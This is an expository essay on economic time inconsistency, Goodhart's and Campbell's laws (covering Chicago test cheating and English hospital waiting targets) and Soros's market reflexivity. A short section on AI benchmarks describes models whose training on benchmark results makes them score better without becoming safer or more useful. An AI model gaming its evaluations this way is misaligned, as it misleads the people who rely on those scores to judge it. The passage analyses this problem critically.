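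The general argument needs only two periods. Let p₁ and p₂ be the government's policies, x₁ and x₂ people's decisions, and S a measure of how well society does, which depends on all four. Because people look ahead, x₁ depends on p₂ as well as p₁. When the second period arrives, the government takes x₁ as given and chooses p₂ so that

∂S/∂p₂ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂p₂) = 0

These terms are the direct effect of a small change in p₂ and its effect through people's second decision. A government choosing the whole plan at the start would also count the effect on people's first decision:

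∂S/∂p₂ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂p₂) + (∂x₁/∂p₂)[∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂x₁)] = 0

The extra term is zero for a rocket. In the flood plain, x₁ is the decision to build houses and p₂ is the decision about levees. The plan is time-inconsistent because of the extra term, since whether people build depends on whether they expect levees.

Before 1977 the case for binding governments to rules looked weak because, as Fischer wrote in 1988, a government not bound by a rule could always adopt any policy that the rule would prescribe. Milton Friedman favoured rules because he thought policymakers knew too little about the timing and size of their policies' effects. Kydland and Prescott's argument holds even when policymakers know these effects. Stokey (2003) points out in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years* that it also holds when all households are identical, so it does not depend on conflicts of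 interest.

### The inflation game

Kydland and Prescott also applied the argument to inflation, and Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, developed it into a game between a government and the public. In a simple version, output y is above normal only when inflation π is higher than people expected, as in the Phillips curve with expectations:

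y = π − π^e

The government wants to minimise the loss

½π² + ½(y − 2)²

so it would like no inflation and output 2% above normal. Barro and Gordon explain why the public might want the same. Income taxes and unemployment benefits can lead people to work less than would be best for everyone, so normal output is too low.

People form their expectations first, and then the government chooses inflation. Its best choice is

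π = 1 + ½π^e

Suppose the policymaker sets inflation at 1 plus half the rate people expect. If people expect zero inflation, the policymaker chooses 1, so people who understand this will not expect zero. The only expectation that comes true is 2, because 1 + ½ × 2 = 2.

| Situation | Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Output | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government keeps a promise of zero inflation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
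| Government breaks the promise once people believe it | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Government cannot commit itself | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Government delivers zero inflation but nobody expected it to | 2 | 0 | −2 | 8 |

Without commitment, the country gets the inflation but no extra output. The government cannot fix this simply by choosing zero inflation, because a surprise fall in inflation causes a recession and a loss of 8.

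Suppose that people learn slowly and expect each year the inflation they saw the year before. If they start by expecting zero, a government that re-optimises each year chooses inflation of 1, then 1.5, then 1.75, rising towards 2. The first year looks like a success, with a loss of 1, but the loss then rises to 2.25, to about 3.1, and eventually to 4.

The government's model is correct throughout. It knows how output responds to surprises and what people expect, and it shares the public's goals. Kydland and Prescott stressed that it may even consider every future consequence of its choice. But by the time it chooses, people have already formed their expectations, so it rightly treats them as fixed. It doesn't take into account that people formed those expectations by working out how it would choose. Like a performatively stable predictor, inflation of 2 is the best response to the behaviour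 it produces, but a different choice would have been better if the government could have committed to it in advance.

Kydland and Prescott simulated a government that used a tax credit to steady business investment. In each round, economists estimated how firms invested, the government chose the best policy assuming that firms would keep investing that way, and firms adapted to the new policy. The process usually settled down. Once it had, the estimates were accurate, so the government was no longer making the mistake Lucas had criticised. But in every such case Kydland and Prescott found another simple rule that did better, typically by a substantial amount. In one example, the first two rounds made the economy steadier, but the final policy was clearly worse than leaving the credit alone. In another, the process never settled, and each round made the fluctuations larger. Because Kydland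 and Prescott chose the parameters, the simulations show that re-planning can do harm, but not how often it does.

### Rules and reputations

Kydland and Prescott proposed taking the choice away from policymakers. They suggested that Congress could legislate simple rules for monetary and fiscal policy that would take effect only after two years. In the inflation game, this delay rules out surprises because people revise their expectations before the new policy begins.

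A binding rule requires someone to enforce it, and it may handle unforeseen events badly. Suppose output is π − π^e + s, where s is a shock that averages zero, has a typical size of one point, and arrives after people have formed their expectations. A rule that always sets inflation at zero then gives an average loss of 2.5. The best rule sets inflation at −½s, which offsets half of each shock and reduces the average loss to 2.25. But people can check that the government is following this rule only if they can measure s. Otherwise the government can claim a bad shock whenever it wants more output.

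The Federal Reserve switched to money supply targets under Volcker in 1979 partly to bind itself. Blinder (2019), in *What does Jerome Powell know that William McChesney Martin didn’t*, quotes Volcker's later explanation that the approach left the Federal Reserve "lashed to the mast" in pursuit of stable prices. Inflation fell, but money growth and interest rates were very erratic, and the Federal Reserve abandoned the approach in 1982. It could do so because nobody outside had imposed the approach on it. According to Blinder, it kept its credibility as an opponent of inflation, which suggests that by then people trusted its record more than its targets.

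A government without a binding rule may still keep its promises so that people will believe it next year. Barro and Gordon assumed that after a broken promise, people expect the no-commitment rate of inflation for one year and then trust the government again. In the example above, breaking the promise lowers the loss by 1 this year and raises it by 2 next year, from 2 to 4. The government will therefore keep its promise if it gives next year's losses more than half the weight of this year's.

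This result depends on the shape of the loss. In Barro and Gordon's own example, every extra point of surprise inflation is equally valuable, and the gain from breaking a promise of zero inflation is as large as the later punishment. A government that gives next year even slightly less weight would break it. The government can keep a promise of somewhat higher inflation, because the gain from cheating falls faster than the punishment as the promised rate rises. If inflation without commitment is 2 and next year's losses have a weight of q, the lowest rate it can credibly promise is

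2(1 − q)/(1 + q)

This is about 0.1 when q is 0.9, and about 0.67 when q is 0.5. Barro and Gordon expected q to fall during wars, when governments care more about immediate needs, and inflation to rise as a result. Governments in debt are also tempted to create surprise inflation, because it reduces the real value of what they owe. The American public debt was about $1 trillion in 1981, so each point of surprise inflation was worth about $10 billion to the government, more than the Federal Reserve earned that year by creating money.

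Reputation can keep a government to its promises only if people can tell when it has broken one, which is hard when inflation also depends on events outside its control. Reputation also fails if everyone knows which year will be the last. The government can't be punished after that year, so it will break its promise then, and people will expect it to. Breaking a promise the year before therefore can't reduce their trust in the final year any further, and the same reasoning extends back to the first year. Barro and Gordon also could not satisfactorily explain how long people would withhold their trust after a broken promise. The inflation rates that the model can sustain depend on that length of time, so it again has several self-consistent outcomes.

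### Appointing someone who dislikes inflation more

Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, proposed that society could do better by appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than society does. Suppose the banker multiplies the inflation term in the loss by λ. Average inflation is then 2/λ, but the banker lets a share λ/(1 + λ) of each shock pass through to output. With typical shocks of one point, the results are:

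| Banker's weight on inflation (λ) | Average inflation | Effect of a one-point shock on output | Society's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, the same as society's | 2 | 0.5 | 4.25 |
| 7 | 0.29 | 0.88 | 2.43 |
| Infinite | 0 | 1 | 2.5 |

The best weight on inflation here is about 7. Rogoff showed that the ideal weight is large but finite, because a central banker who cared only about inflation would do nothing to soften recessions.

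Other economists found ways to avoid this trade-off in theory. Carl Walsh suggested a contract that penalises the banker in proportion to inflation. In this example, a penalty of 2 for each point brings average inflation to zero while leaving the banker free to offset half of each shock, so the loss is 2.25, as under the best rule. *Optimal Inflation Targets, `Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts* proposes telling a banker who shares society's preferences to aim for less inflation than society wants. If the banker's target is −2, the temptation to raise output brings average inflation up to zero. The target matches the contract only if changes in output do not persist from one year to the next. All these arrangements also require the government not to interfere with the banker, even just before an election.

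### Treating past promises as part of the situation

Dynamic programming, the usual method for solving optimal control problems, describes the present by a few state variables, such as a rocket's position and speed. It assumes that a planner needs to know only these to choose well from now on. This assumption fails when people's earlier decisions depended on what they expected the planner to do later. Marcet and Marimon (2009), in *Recursive Contracts*, restored the method by adding another state variable, μ, that summarises the planner's past commitments.

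In the inflation game without shocks, μ is 2, because at zero inflation the loss rises at a rate of 2 for each point of inflation that people expect. Once people expect zero, the planner minimises

½π² + ½(π − 2)² + μπ

If μ is 2, the planner's best choice is zero inflation, so it keeps its promise even though it has re-optimised. Resetting μ to 0 leads it to choose inflation of 1 and break the promise. Marcet and Marimon describe the standard time-inconsistency problem as this kind of reset. The term μπ has the same effect as Walsh's penalty, except that the planner imposes it on itself.

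The record can also build up over time. Marcet and Marimon consider a partnership whose members share their risks, but any member may leave if he would be better off alone. Whenever someone is tempted to leave, the planner gives his interests more weight from then on. His consumption rises immediately and for many periods afterwards, which is a cheaper way to keep him than one large payment.

The method specifies what a committed planner should calculate, but it gives the planner no reason to stay committed. A government free to reset μ would be tempted to do so every year. The method is therefore better suited to a planner whose objective someone else has fixed and can inspect, which might include an AI system that re-plans at every step.

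### Whether central banks need tying down

Blinder doubts that central banks face this temptation. According to the book review *Central Banking in Theory and Practice, by Alan S. Blinder* (1998), his answer to the inflation game is that a central bank should aim for the natural rate of unemployment, the rate that goes with normal output. If the government in the example wanted output of 0 instead of 2, its best choice would be half the inflation people expected, so its choice would match their expectations only at zero inflation. Blinder, who was vice chairman of the Federal Reserve in the mid-1990s, writes that the Fed interprets its legal duty to pursue "maximum employment" as aiming for the natural rate.

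This is a strong objection to the game as a description of modern central banks. It gives less reason to expect low inflation, because central banks can only estimate the natural rate. A central bank that overestimates normal output by two points will make the same choices as one that deliberately aims two points too high. High inflation in the past is therefore weak evidence that policymakers gave in to temptation. They may have misjudged normal output or, as Blinder emphasises for the 1970s, faced a jump in oil prices.

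Bennett McCallum made a related objection in *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence* (1995). He argued that a central bank can understand that systematic surprises are impossible and stop attempting them. It can still respond to recessions, because how strongly it responds to shocks is separate from how much inflation it allows on average. The best rule in the example sets inflation at −½s, which responds to each shock but averages zero. In the game, a bank following this rule could gain in any single year by cheating. McCallum argued that it need not cheat, though the public still has to be convinced that it won't.

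The main evidence for constraining central banks came from comparisons of industrial countries, in which countries with more independent central banks had lower average inflation. Posen (1995), in *Declarations Are Not Enough*, argued that opposition to inflation from banks and other financial firms explained both the independence and the low inflation. He built an index of how effective this opposition was likely to be. Countries scored higher if banks could offer several kinds of financial service, if the central bank did not supervise them, if the country was federal, and if its legislature had few parties.

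Posen tested the index on 17 industrial countries from 1950 to 1989, using averages for each decade. Countries with higher scores had more independent central banks. They also had lower inflation, by 1.3 percentage points per year for a typical difference in score. Once he controlled for the index, legal independence had no significant effect on inflation. The same was true in a sample of 32 countries that included developing ones.

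These results are good evidence that the simple correlation does not establish cause, but they don't show that independence has no effect. Institutions changed slowly, so four decades of data from 17 countries contain much less information than 68 separate cases would. The index is also closely related to independence, so their effects are hard to separate. Financial opposition to inflation may work partly by protecting the central bank's independence, as Posen believed.

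The cost of reducing inflation provides a more direct test of credibility. In the inflation game, moving from 2 to zero costs 8 in the first year if people don't believe the promise and 2 if they do. If independence makes promises credible, countries with independent central banks should have lower sacrifice ratios, meaning they lose less output for each point by which they reduce inflation. Posen cited three studies in which independence seemed to make disinflation more costly. *Central Bank Independence in Retrospect*, a Reserve Bank of Australia speech looking back at one of these studies, recalls that Germany's sacrifice ratio was no lower than those of countries with less independent central banks, despite the Bundesbank's reputation. But *Central Bank Independence, Speed of Disinflation and the Sacrifice Ratio* (Diana and Sidiropoulos, 2004) found lower sacrifice ratios where central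 banks were more independent, using data from 18 industrial countries between 1960 and 1990.

These conflicting results leave the benefit uncertain. OMFIF's *Central bank credibility* (2026), a commentary from a central banking think tank, suggests that credibility has little effect on everyday prices and wages and matters mainly after a large shock, when it stops prices and wages from pushing each other up. If so, studies of ordinary disinflations could miss most of its value. The idea is hard to test, though, because large shocks are rare.

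McCallum also argued that a government that cannot commit itself to low inflation cannot commit itself to enforcing a central banker's contract either, so the contract only relocates the problem. This seems too strong where changing the law takes time and attracts attention, since people would see the inflation coming and the government would gain little from it. But a government may not need to change the law if it can appoint an ally as governor. Lambert, Kokas and Michaelides (2025) used biographies, press coverage and expert opinions to study how governments have chosen central bank governors since the 1980s. They found that appointments became more political, particularly after reforms meant to protect central banks from politicians, and that political appointments were associated with less independence in practice and worse economic results. Governments may be more likely to appoint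 allies when the economy is already in trouble, so the appointments may not have caused all of the poor results.

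## Measures that become targets: Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

The best-known warning about money supply targets came from Britain, before the Federal Reserve gave up its own targets in 1982. In 1971 the British authorities adopted a new way of managing the money supply. The Bank of England economist Charles Goodhart called the results "troublesome and at times unhappy" in *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984), which reprints a paper he gave in Sydney in 1975. In a later account, reposted as *goodharts law* (2018), he recalled that the oil shock and the property crash of 1973 and 1974 would probably have weakened the old statistical relationships anyway, but he was struck that the breakdowns seemed most extreme for the measures of money that the authorities had chosen as targets.

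Goodhart therefore told the Sydney conference that any regularity economists observe "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He meant this as a humorous aside. The regularities probably broke down partly because money has close substitutes. If officials restrain one kind of deposit, banks can offer another that the official figure leaves out. The popular version of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who was writing about British universities in the 1990s.

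The American psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar conclusion in the 1970s while studying how to evaluate social programmes. Campbell's law holds that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will distort the activity it was meant to monitor. In Texarkana, for example, a school programme paid contractors according to how much their pupils' test scores rose, and the contractors taught the answers to questions on the final test. When some American police forces were under pressure to solve a higher proportion of crimes, a burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to unsolved burglaries, possibly including some he hadn't committed. Campbell took this evidence seriously but admitted that most of it was anecdotal.

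Both laws resemble the Lucas critique, but people in Lucas's examples react to what they expect the government to do, while people in Campbell's react to being measured and rewarded, whether or not anyone has made a forecast. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that, conversely, drivers can make a predicted travel time wrong without trying to manipulate it.

### Four ways a measure can fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways that pursuing a measure can weaken its connection to the goal: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

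Regressional failures occur when people select on a measure that is partly noise. Suppose a school district ranks applicants for teaching jobs by a test. Their skill averages 50, with a standard deviation of 10, and each score equals skill plus a random error that averages zero and has the same standard deviation. On average, luck accounts for half the amount by which a score exceeds 50, so applicants who score 80 have an average skill of 50 + ½ × 30 = 65. The district should still hire them, but it will be disappointed if it expects a skill of 80. *Embedded Agency* (2019) says this kind of failure seems the easiest to beat, because Bayesian statistics can allow for the noise. But correcting the prediction to 65 doesn't give the district a better way to rank the applicants.

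If the errors follow a bell curve, a higher score always means higher expected skill. That can change when very large errors are more common. Suppose a clerical mistake gives one applicant in a thousand a random score between 0 and 200. An applicant who scores 100 has an expected skill of about 73, but one who scores 120 has an expected skill of only about 51, because hardly anyone could reach 120 without a clerical mistake. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that Goodhart's law depends critically on how often such extreme gaps between the measure and the goal occur. In their weak version of the law, pushing the measure too far is useless for the goal, as it is here. In the strong version, it does harm, as it would if the highest scores belonged to unusually bad teachers who had bought the answers.

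Extremal failures occur when people push a measure so high that they leave the conditions in which its relationship to the goal was observed. For example, wind speed usually rises with height near the ground, but the relationship changes above the lowest layer of the atmosphere. A formula fitted to measurements from short masts could therefore badly mislead someone looking for the windiest height.

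Causal failures occur when someone's intervention breaks the connection between the measure and the goal. Pupils who have learned more usually get higher marks, but a teacher who raises the marks directly does not increase what pupils have learned. Similarly, if a company builds enough windmills where its model predicts strong winds, the windmills will slow the wind.

Adversarial failures involve other people with their own aims. Manheim and Garrabrant include Campbell's law and the "cobra effect" as examples. The cobra effect is named after a possibly untrue story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a British reward for dead ones.

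Only adversarial failures require people to react to the measure. The district could be disappointed by its new teachers even if the applicants never knew it was scoring them. Some examples of Goodhart's law therefore don't involve reflexivity, and the distinction affects the remedy. The district can allow for ordinary noise once it has measured it, but if applicants start buying answers, that measurement will be out of date.

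### Rewarding one task among several

A target can do harm even if nobody cheats. In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed workers who have several tasks, only some of which their employer can measure well. In a simple version, a teacher spends t hours a week on skills that appear in a test and u hours on everything else, such as encouraging curiosity. She receives a bonus of b for each hour's worth of progress on the test, and chooses her hours to maximise

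(30 + b)t + 30u − ½t² − ½u² − ktu

The 30s represent her satisfaction from teaching, and the squared terms represent her growing tiredness. The number k sets how much more tiring each task becomes as she spends time on the other. If k is 0.5 and there is no bonus, she spends 20 hours on each. A bonus of 12 raises tested teaching, t, to 36 hours and cuts untested teaching, u, to 12. She works eight more hours in total, but her pupils get eight fewer hours of untested teaching.

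In this example, the bonus removes one hour of untested teaching for every two hours of tested teaching it adds, so it does more harm than good if an untested hour is worth more than twice as much as a tested one. If k were zero, the two tasks wouldn't compete, and the bonus wouldn't reduce untested teaching. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that weak incentives may be best when important work is hard to measure. Adding more measures may not solve the problem. Bevan and Hood (2006) write in *What's Measured Is What Matters* that the theory predicts significant distortion whether an employer uses a few good measures or many poor ones.

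Soviet factories worked to production targets for some 60 years and had this problem and others. Campbell noted that a nail factory would make the largest nails if judged by weight and the smallest if judged by number. Bevan and Hood add that planners based each year's target on the previous year's output, so managers avoided doing too well. The economist Alec Nove wrote that a wise director met the plan by "105 per cent, but never 125 per cent".

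### Cheating in Chicago's schools

Jacob and Levitt, in *Rotten Apples* (2003), provided much firmer evidence than Campbell had. They used every answer that Chicago public school pupils in grades 3 to 8 gave on a standardized test between 1993 and 2000 to estimate how often teachers or administrators cheated on the tests.

They looked for two signs. The first was a large rise in a class's scores followed by a small rise or a fall, since pupils can't retain knowledge they never had. Let g be the class's rank for its gain this year, from 0 for the lowest in the city to 1 for the highest, and let h be the same pupils' rank for their gain next year. The measure was

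g² + (1 − h)²

A class that ranks in the middle both times gets 0.5, while one that falls from 0.95 to 0.1 gets about 1.7. The second sign was a suspicious pattern of answers, such as many pupils giving identical answers to a block of consecutive questions, or missing easy questions and getting hard ones right.

Either sign alone could have an innocent explanation, but the two were only weakly related in classes unlikely to have cheated. Jacob and Levitt could therefore estimate the amount of cheating from how often the signs occurred together. They found serious cheating in at least 4% to 5% of classes a year. The true figure is probably higher, because the method misses subtler help, such as giving students extra time. It also missed many moderate cases when they tested it on answers they had altered themselves.

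The best evidence that the method detected cheating came from a retest that teachers could not influence. Scores fell sharply in the suspected classes, while the other classes kept their gains. After new leaders took over the school system in 1996 and gave the tests more weight, especially for low-achieving pupils, cheating rose sharply in low-achieving classes but not in others. These results strongly support Campbell's claim that pressure corrupts an indicator. The scores may still have been useful, since the method found no serious cheating in most classes. The results also do not measure how far teachers neglected untested subjects, which could have affected many more pupils.

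### Waiting times in English hospitals

From 2000 the British government set increasingly strict limits on how long patients in England could wait for hospital treatment, under a system that critics called "targets and terror". The government published a rating of up to three stars for each hospital, and managers who missed the targets could lose their jobs.

Official performance improved quickly. Bevan and Hood report that 23% of patients spent more than four hours in emergency departments in 2002, but only 5.3% did in the spring of 2004. By March 2003 almost nobody in England was officially waiting more than a year for planned treatment. In Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, which had no such system, 10%, 16% and 22% of patients on the list were waiting that long.

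Some of the improvement was false. Ambulance services had to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, and inspectors found that a third of the services had "corrected" response times to fall below that limit. Some hospitals kept patients waiting outside in ambulances until staff were confident of treating them within four hours of arrival, which left fewer ambulances for other emergencies. Others put trolleys in hallways and counted them as beds. One hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. At least 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result. This is the diversion of effort that Holmström and Milgrom described.

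Bevan and Hood concluded that nobody knew how much of the improvement was genuine, because nobody had systematically audited the figures. Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2007), in *Did 'targets and terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?*, addressed this question by comparing England with Scotland. They subtracted the change in Scotland from the change in England to cancel out anything that affected both countries equally. By this estimate, the English system reduced the share of patients waiting over six months by about 20%, over nine months by about 35%, and over a year by about 60%.

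False entries in the official waiting lists cannot easily explain these results, because hospital discharge records, which neither government used to monitor the targets, also showed a clear effect. The estimated effect shrank but remained when Propper and colleagues allowed for differences in staffing. They could not separate the effect of the targets from that of the penalties and publicity. The comparison also revealed that Scotland's figures for December 2002 left out 28% of the people waiting, for reasons such as having postponed treatment or having a condition that doctors considered a low priority. Scotland appeared to meet its 12-month limit, but would not have met it under England's rules for counting patients.

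In a second paper, *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care*, Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2008) looked for harm elsewhere in the system. The targets had cut the average wait by 13 days. Hospitals had taken some patients off the lists, temporarily or permanently, but the researchers found no sign that hospitals had treated fewer emergencies or that the quality of care had fallen, and some measures of quality improved. These averages are consistent with the evidence from the eye clinic, since a serious failure in one department could easily go unnoticed in national data.

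Hospitals may also have moved some of the waiting to a stage that no target covered. Healthcare Economist's *Will a VA scandal happen in England* (2014) quotes a study by Marques and others, which found that official waits fell drastically between 2006 and 2009 but patients' total waiting time did not. Patients with shorter official waits had spent longer having tests and consultations before they joined the list. The discharge records that Propper and colleagues used counted waits only from the decision to admit a patient, so they would not have shown such a shift. But Propper's study covered earlier years, when the longest waits were much longer, so both findings could be correct.

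The evidence on emergency departments is more favourable to targets. Club Troppo's *When big brother knows best* (2018) quotes a study estimating that the four-hour limit shortened affected patients' waits by 19 minutes and reduced deaths by 14%. Doctors also gave more intensive treatment and admitted more patients, sometimes presumably to meet the limit. The researchers found strong but not conclusive evidence that faster treatment, rather than the extra admissions, had saved lives.

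The two laws therefore describe a common tendency, and the damage it does varies from case to case. The official figures became a poorer guide to what patients experienced. In 2004–05 hospitals reported that 96% of emergency patients left within four hours, but only 77% of patients surveyed said they had. Yet waits also seem to have shortened. Strathern's sentence is about the measure, and a policy can succeed even if it makes the measure less reliable.

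Propper and colleagues suggest that a target may work better when people widely agree that performance needs to improve. Patients also value shorter waits in themselves, which probably helped. A test score, by contrast, matters mainly as evidence of what a pupil has learned, so a higher score from cheating is worth nothing to the school.

### Correcting for manipulation

Goodhart returned to the subject nearly half a century after his Sydney paper. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, consider a formula that statisticians fit to honest data and then apply to people who know it and can falsify their data at a cost. This is close to the setting of strategic classification. If the formula adds β points to a person's score for each unit of some characteristic, and exaggerating by a units costs him ½ca², he again does best to change his data by β/c units, which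 makes his score too high by

β × β/c = β²/c

If β is 2 and c is 4, everyone exaggerates by half a unit and gets one point too many. The statistician can subtract one point from every score, which makes the scores as accurate as they would be with honest data. But each person still loses ½ × 4 × 0.5² = 0.5 by exaggerating, which he does just to keep his score from being too low.

The correct adjustment depends on what determines the cost of falsifying data. In accounting, for example, the cost may depend on the percentage by which a firm inflates a figure, so large firms can inflate theirs by larger amounts. The statistician then has to make the formula less sensitive, reducing β from 2 to about 1.46, instead of subtracting the same amount from everyone. In both cases she predicts how people would respond to each possible formula and chooses one that allows for their response. This is essentially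 the structural approach to the Lucas critique, with the cost of falsifying data as the deep parameter.

The correction works perfectly only if the statistician knows how hard it is for people to falsify their data, and it is equally hard for everyone. If some people can falsify more easily than others, subtracting one point from everyone penalises those who are honest or bad at falsifying. Even a perfect correction doesn't prevent people from wasting effort on falsification. Halving β would cut that waste by three-quarters, but the formula would make less use of real differences between people. Hennessy and Goodhart show that statisticians who care only about accuracy will choose a more sensitive formula than is best for society, because the burden of falsification falls on other people.

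### AI benchmarks as targets

Companies and governments judge AI models partly by benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. In *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, a 2026 article in the magazine Issues in Science and Technology, Urs Gasser, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Fabienne Marco argue that benchmarks have become targets. As developers learn what evaluators look for, a model can get better at the tests without becoming safer or more useful.

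They think the problem is worse for AI than for people. A teacher who wants to raise scores has to study the test, devise a method and carry it out, and people often ignore even obvious shortcuts. With AI, benchmark results become part of the reward that a model's training maximises, so the model adapts without anyone planning it. This happens only when developers train a model on a benchmark or something similar, as they might with a formal safety specification. If they merely release whichever version scores highest, they are selecting on a noisy measure, like the school district with its applicants, and should expect the model to do somewhat less well in use.

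Testing a model on new tasks can reveal both problems, much as the retest did in Chicago. But Chicago's teachers could not influence the retest, and an outside evaluator caught the contractors in Texarkana. Gasser and colleagues mainly complain that AI evaluation has no real outsiders, because the same competitive pressures shape both the models and the tests.

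## Reflexivity in financial markets

Financial markets also lack an outside check. The value of a share depends on profits that the company has not yet earned, so investors judge it partly by its price, and their own buying and selling sets that price. George Soros, a hedge fund manager who had studied with the philosopher Karl Popper, based a theory of markets on this circularity in *The Alchemy of Finance* (1987). Economists largely ignored the theory until the 2008 financial crisis. Soros restated it in *Fallibility, reflexivity, and the human uncertainty principle* (2014).

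### Soros's theory of booms and busts

Soros holds that thinking has two functions. People use the cognitive function to understand the world and the manipulative function to change it to their advantage, so their views and the facts shape each other. Someone who says "I love you", for example, may change the other person's feelings, and the response may change the speaker's own. Similarly, investors try to work out what a company is worth while their trades affect its value. Soros adds that people are fallible, and that anyone's overall view of such a situation will be biased, inconsistent or both.

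An overvalued share price can raise the earnings per share it is supposed to reflect. Suppose a company earns $1 million a year and has a million shares, which investors overvalue at $20 each. It buys another company that also earns $1 million a year for $10 million, which it pays with 500,000 new shares. The combined company earns $2 million on 1.5 million shares, so earnings per share rise from $1 to $1.33, although neither business has improved. Investors who mistake this for growth may bid the price up further, so the company can make its next $10 million purchase with fewer new shares.

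In Soros's account, every bubble combines a real trend with a misconception about it. In his simplest example, a property boom, the trend is easy credit and the misconception is that property values do not depend on how readily banks lend. To use invented numbers, suppose a house costs $60,000 plus half of whatever a buyer can borrow. If banks lend 80% of the price, the house costs $100,000 and the loan is $80,000.

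At first few people notice that credit has become easier. Then more buyers arrive and prices rise. Borrowers in difficulty can sell at a profit, so few default, and banks conclude that lending is safe. They start to lend 90% of the price, which raises the price to about $109,000 and the loan to about $98,000. If the boom survives a setback, people become even more confident. Eventually many realise that prices are too high, but they keep buying for a while out of inertia. When prices start to fall, banks cut their loans to 60% of the price, and the price falls to about $86,000, well below what recent buyers owe. Forced sales can push it even lower, which is why Soros expects busts to be faster than booms.

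The banks thought a $98,000 loan on a $109,000 house left them an $11,000 cushion, but their own decision to lend less reduced the house's value by more than twice that amount.

Soros explains the international debt crisis of 1982 in the same way. Banks judged countries such as Brazil by the ratio of debt to output, or of debt payments to exports. Heavy lending in the 1970s improved these ratios, which encouraged more lending, until Volcker's high interest rates ended the process.

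### Whether the theory is testable or new

Popper held that a theory is scientific only if some observation could refute it. Soros concedes that by this standard his own theory and the orthodox one are both "pseudo-scientific". In his theory, a boom may or may not meet a setback and may end at any point, so it is hard to name a price path that would count against the theory. He replies that he tested his ideas by betting on them, but his fortune is weak evidence because many investors have bet on theories and we hear mostly about the winners.

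Beinhocker (2013) gives a better reply in *Reflexivity, complexity, and the nature of social science* by separating prediction from forecasting. Evolutionary theory cannot forecast which species will appear next, but Darwin predicted that fossils from before the Cambrian period should exist, and researchers found them about a century later. A theory of bubbles could likewise be testable without giving the date of the next crash. Beinhocker thinks the historical record supports the phases that Soros describes, but he reports no formal test, and phases are easy to find in a price chart after a crash.

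Beinhocker also tried to define a reflexive system precisely. It needs an environment and at least one agent, who has a goal, perceives the environment, acts on it, and has an internal model linking perceptions to actions. Since even a thermostat meets these conditions, he adds two more. Agents must revise their models as they learn, sometimes changing a model's rules as well as its numbers, and the system must be complex, with many different agents interacting and effects out of proportion to their causes. He counts a market full of trading programs as reflexive, and also a lone bacterium swimming towards sugar, though the bacterium is hard to reconcile with the requirement for many agents. Soros had limited reflexivity to systems with thinking participants, but after reading Beinhocker he agreed that he had separated the natural and social sciences too sharply.

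Other critics say that Soros was stating the obvious and standard models already contain feedback. The house price example is indeed an ordinary fixed-point problem. In 1997 the economists Nobuhiro Kiyotaki and John Moore published a model in which everyone has rational expectations and firms borrow against their land. A fall in land prices reduces lending, which lowers land prices again. Beinhocker answers that rational expectations leaves out fallibility. *Fallibility in formal macroeconomics and finance theory* (2013) also argues that standard theory assumes away errors that nobody can assign a probability to.

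Soros differs from Kiyotaki and Moore mainly in assuming that bankers mistakenly overlook the effect of credit on land prices, which the borrowers in Kiyotaki and Moore's model understand. Researchers could investigate this by asking bankers, during a boom, how they think house prices would change if every bank lent less.

### Counting the price changes that trigger others

Physicists have tried to measure reflexivity without asking anyone what they believe. Filimonov and Sornette (2012), in *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets*, borrowed a model that seismologists use for aftershocks, called a Hawkes process. In this model, the rate of price changes at time t is

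λ(t) = μ + the sum of φ(t − tᵢ) over all past price changes

Here μ is the rate of price changes caused by outside news. Each past change, at time tᵢ, raises the current rate by φ(t − tᵢ), which fades over time. The area under φ is the branching ratio, n, the average number of further changes that each change directly triggers.

A piece of news that moves the price once triggers n more changes on average, which trigger n² more, and so on. The average total is

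1 + n + n² + … = 1/(1 − n)

and a fraction n of these changes come from inside the market. If n is 0.3, each outside event leads to about 1.4 price changes, including the first. If n is 0.7 it leads to about 3.3, and if n is 0.95 it leads to 20. As n approaches 1, the average total grows without limit, and physicists call the market "critical".

Filimonov and Sornette applied the model to 24 million price changes in a futures contract on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. They fitted it separately to periods of 10 to 30 minutes. The branching ratio was about 0.3 in the late 1990s and between 0.7 and 0.8 from 2007 to 2010. They linked this rise to the spread of computer trading. On 6 May 2010, when a large order set off a burst of automated selling known as the flash crash, the ratio rose from 0.72 to 0.95. The ratio hardly changed on 27 April 2010, when a cut in Greece's credit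 rating caused a price drop of similar size.

The contrast between the two days is suggestive, but a regulator who wanted a crash warning would also need to know how often the ratio jumps when no crash follows. The ratio also captures only part of what Soros meant, because the data don't include beliefs or company profits. If an investor splits one large order into a hundred small ones, n can go up even though nobody has reacted to anybody else.

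### Why the estimates disagree

Hardiman, Bercot and Bouchaud (2013), in *Critical reflexivity in financial markets*, studied the same contract and found a branching ratio close to 1 throughout 1998–2011. They fitted the model to two months of trading at a time and let the influence of each price change fade much more slowly. In their view, Filimonov and Sornette had missed every reaction that took longer than half an hour.

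To show how this could produce a false trend, they simulated a market in which n was always 1 but reactions became faster over the years. When they applied the half-hour method to the simulated data, they got a ratio below 1 that rose steadily because more and more of the reactions fell within the half-hour. If they are right, markets have become faster but not more reflexive.

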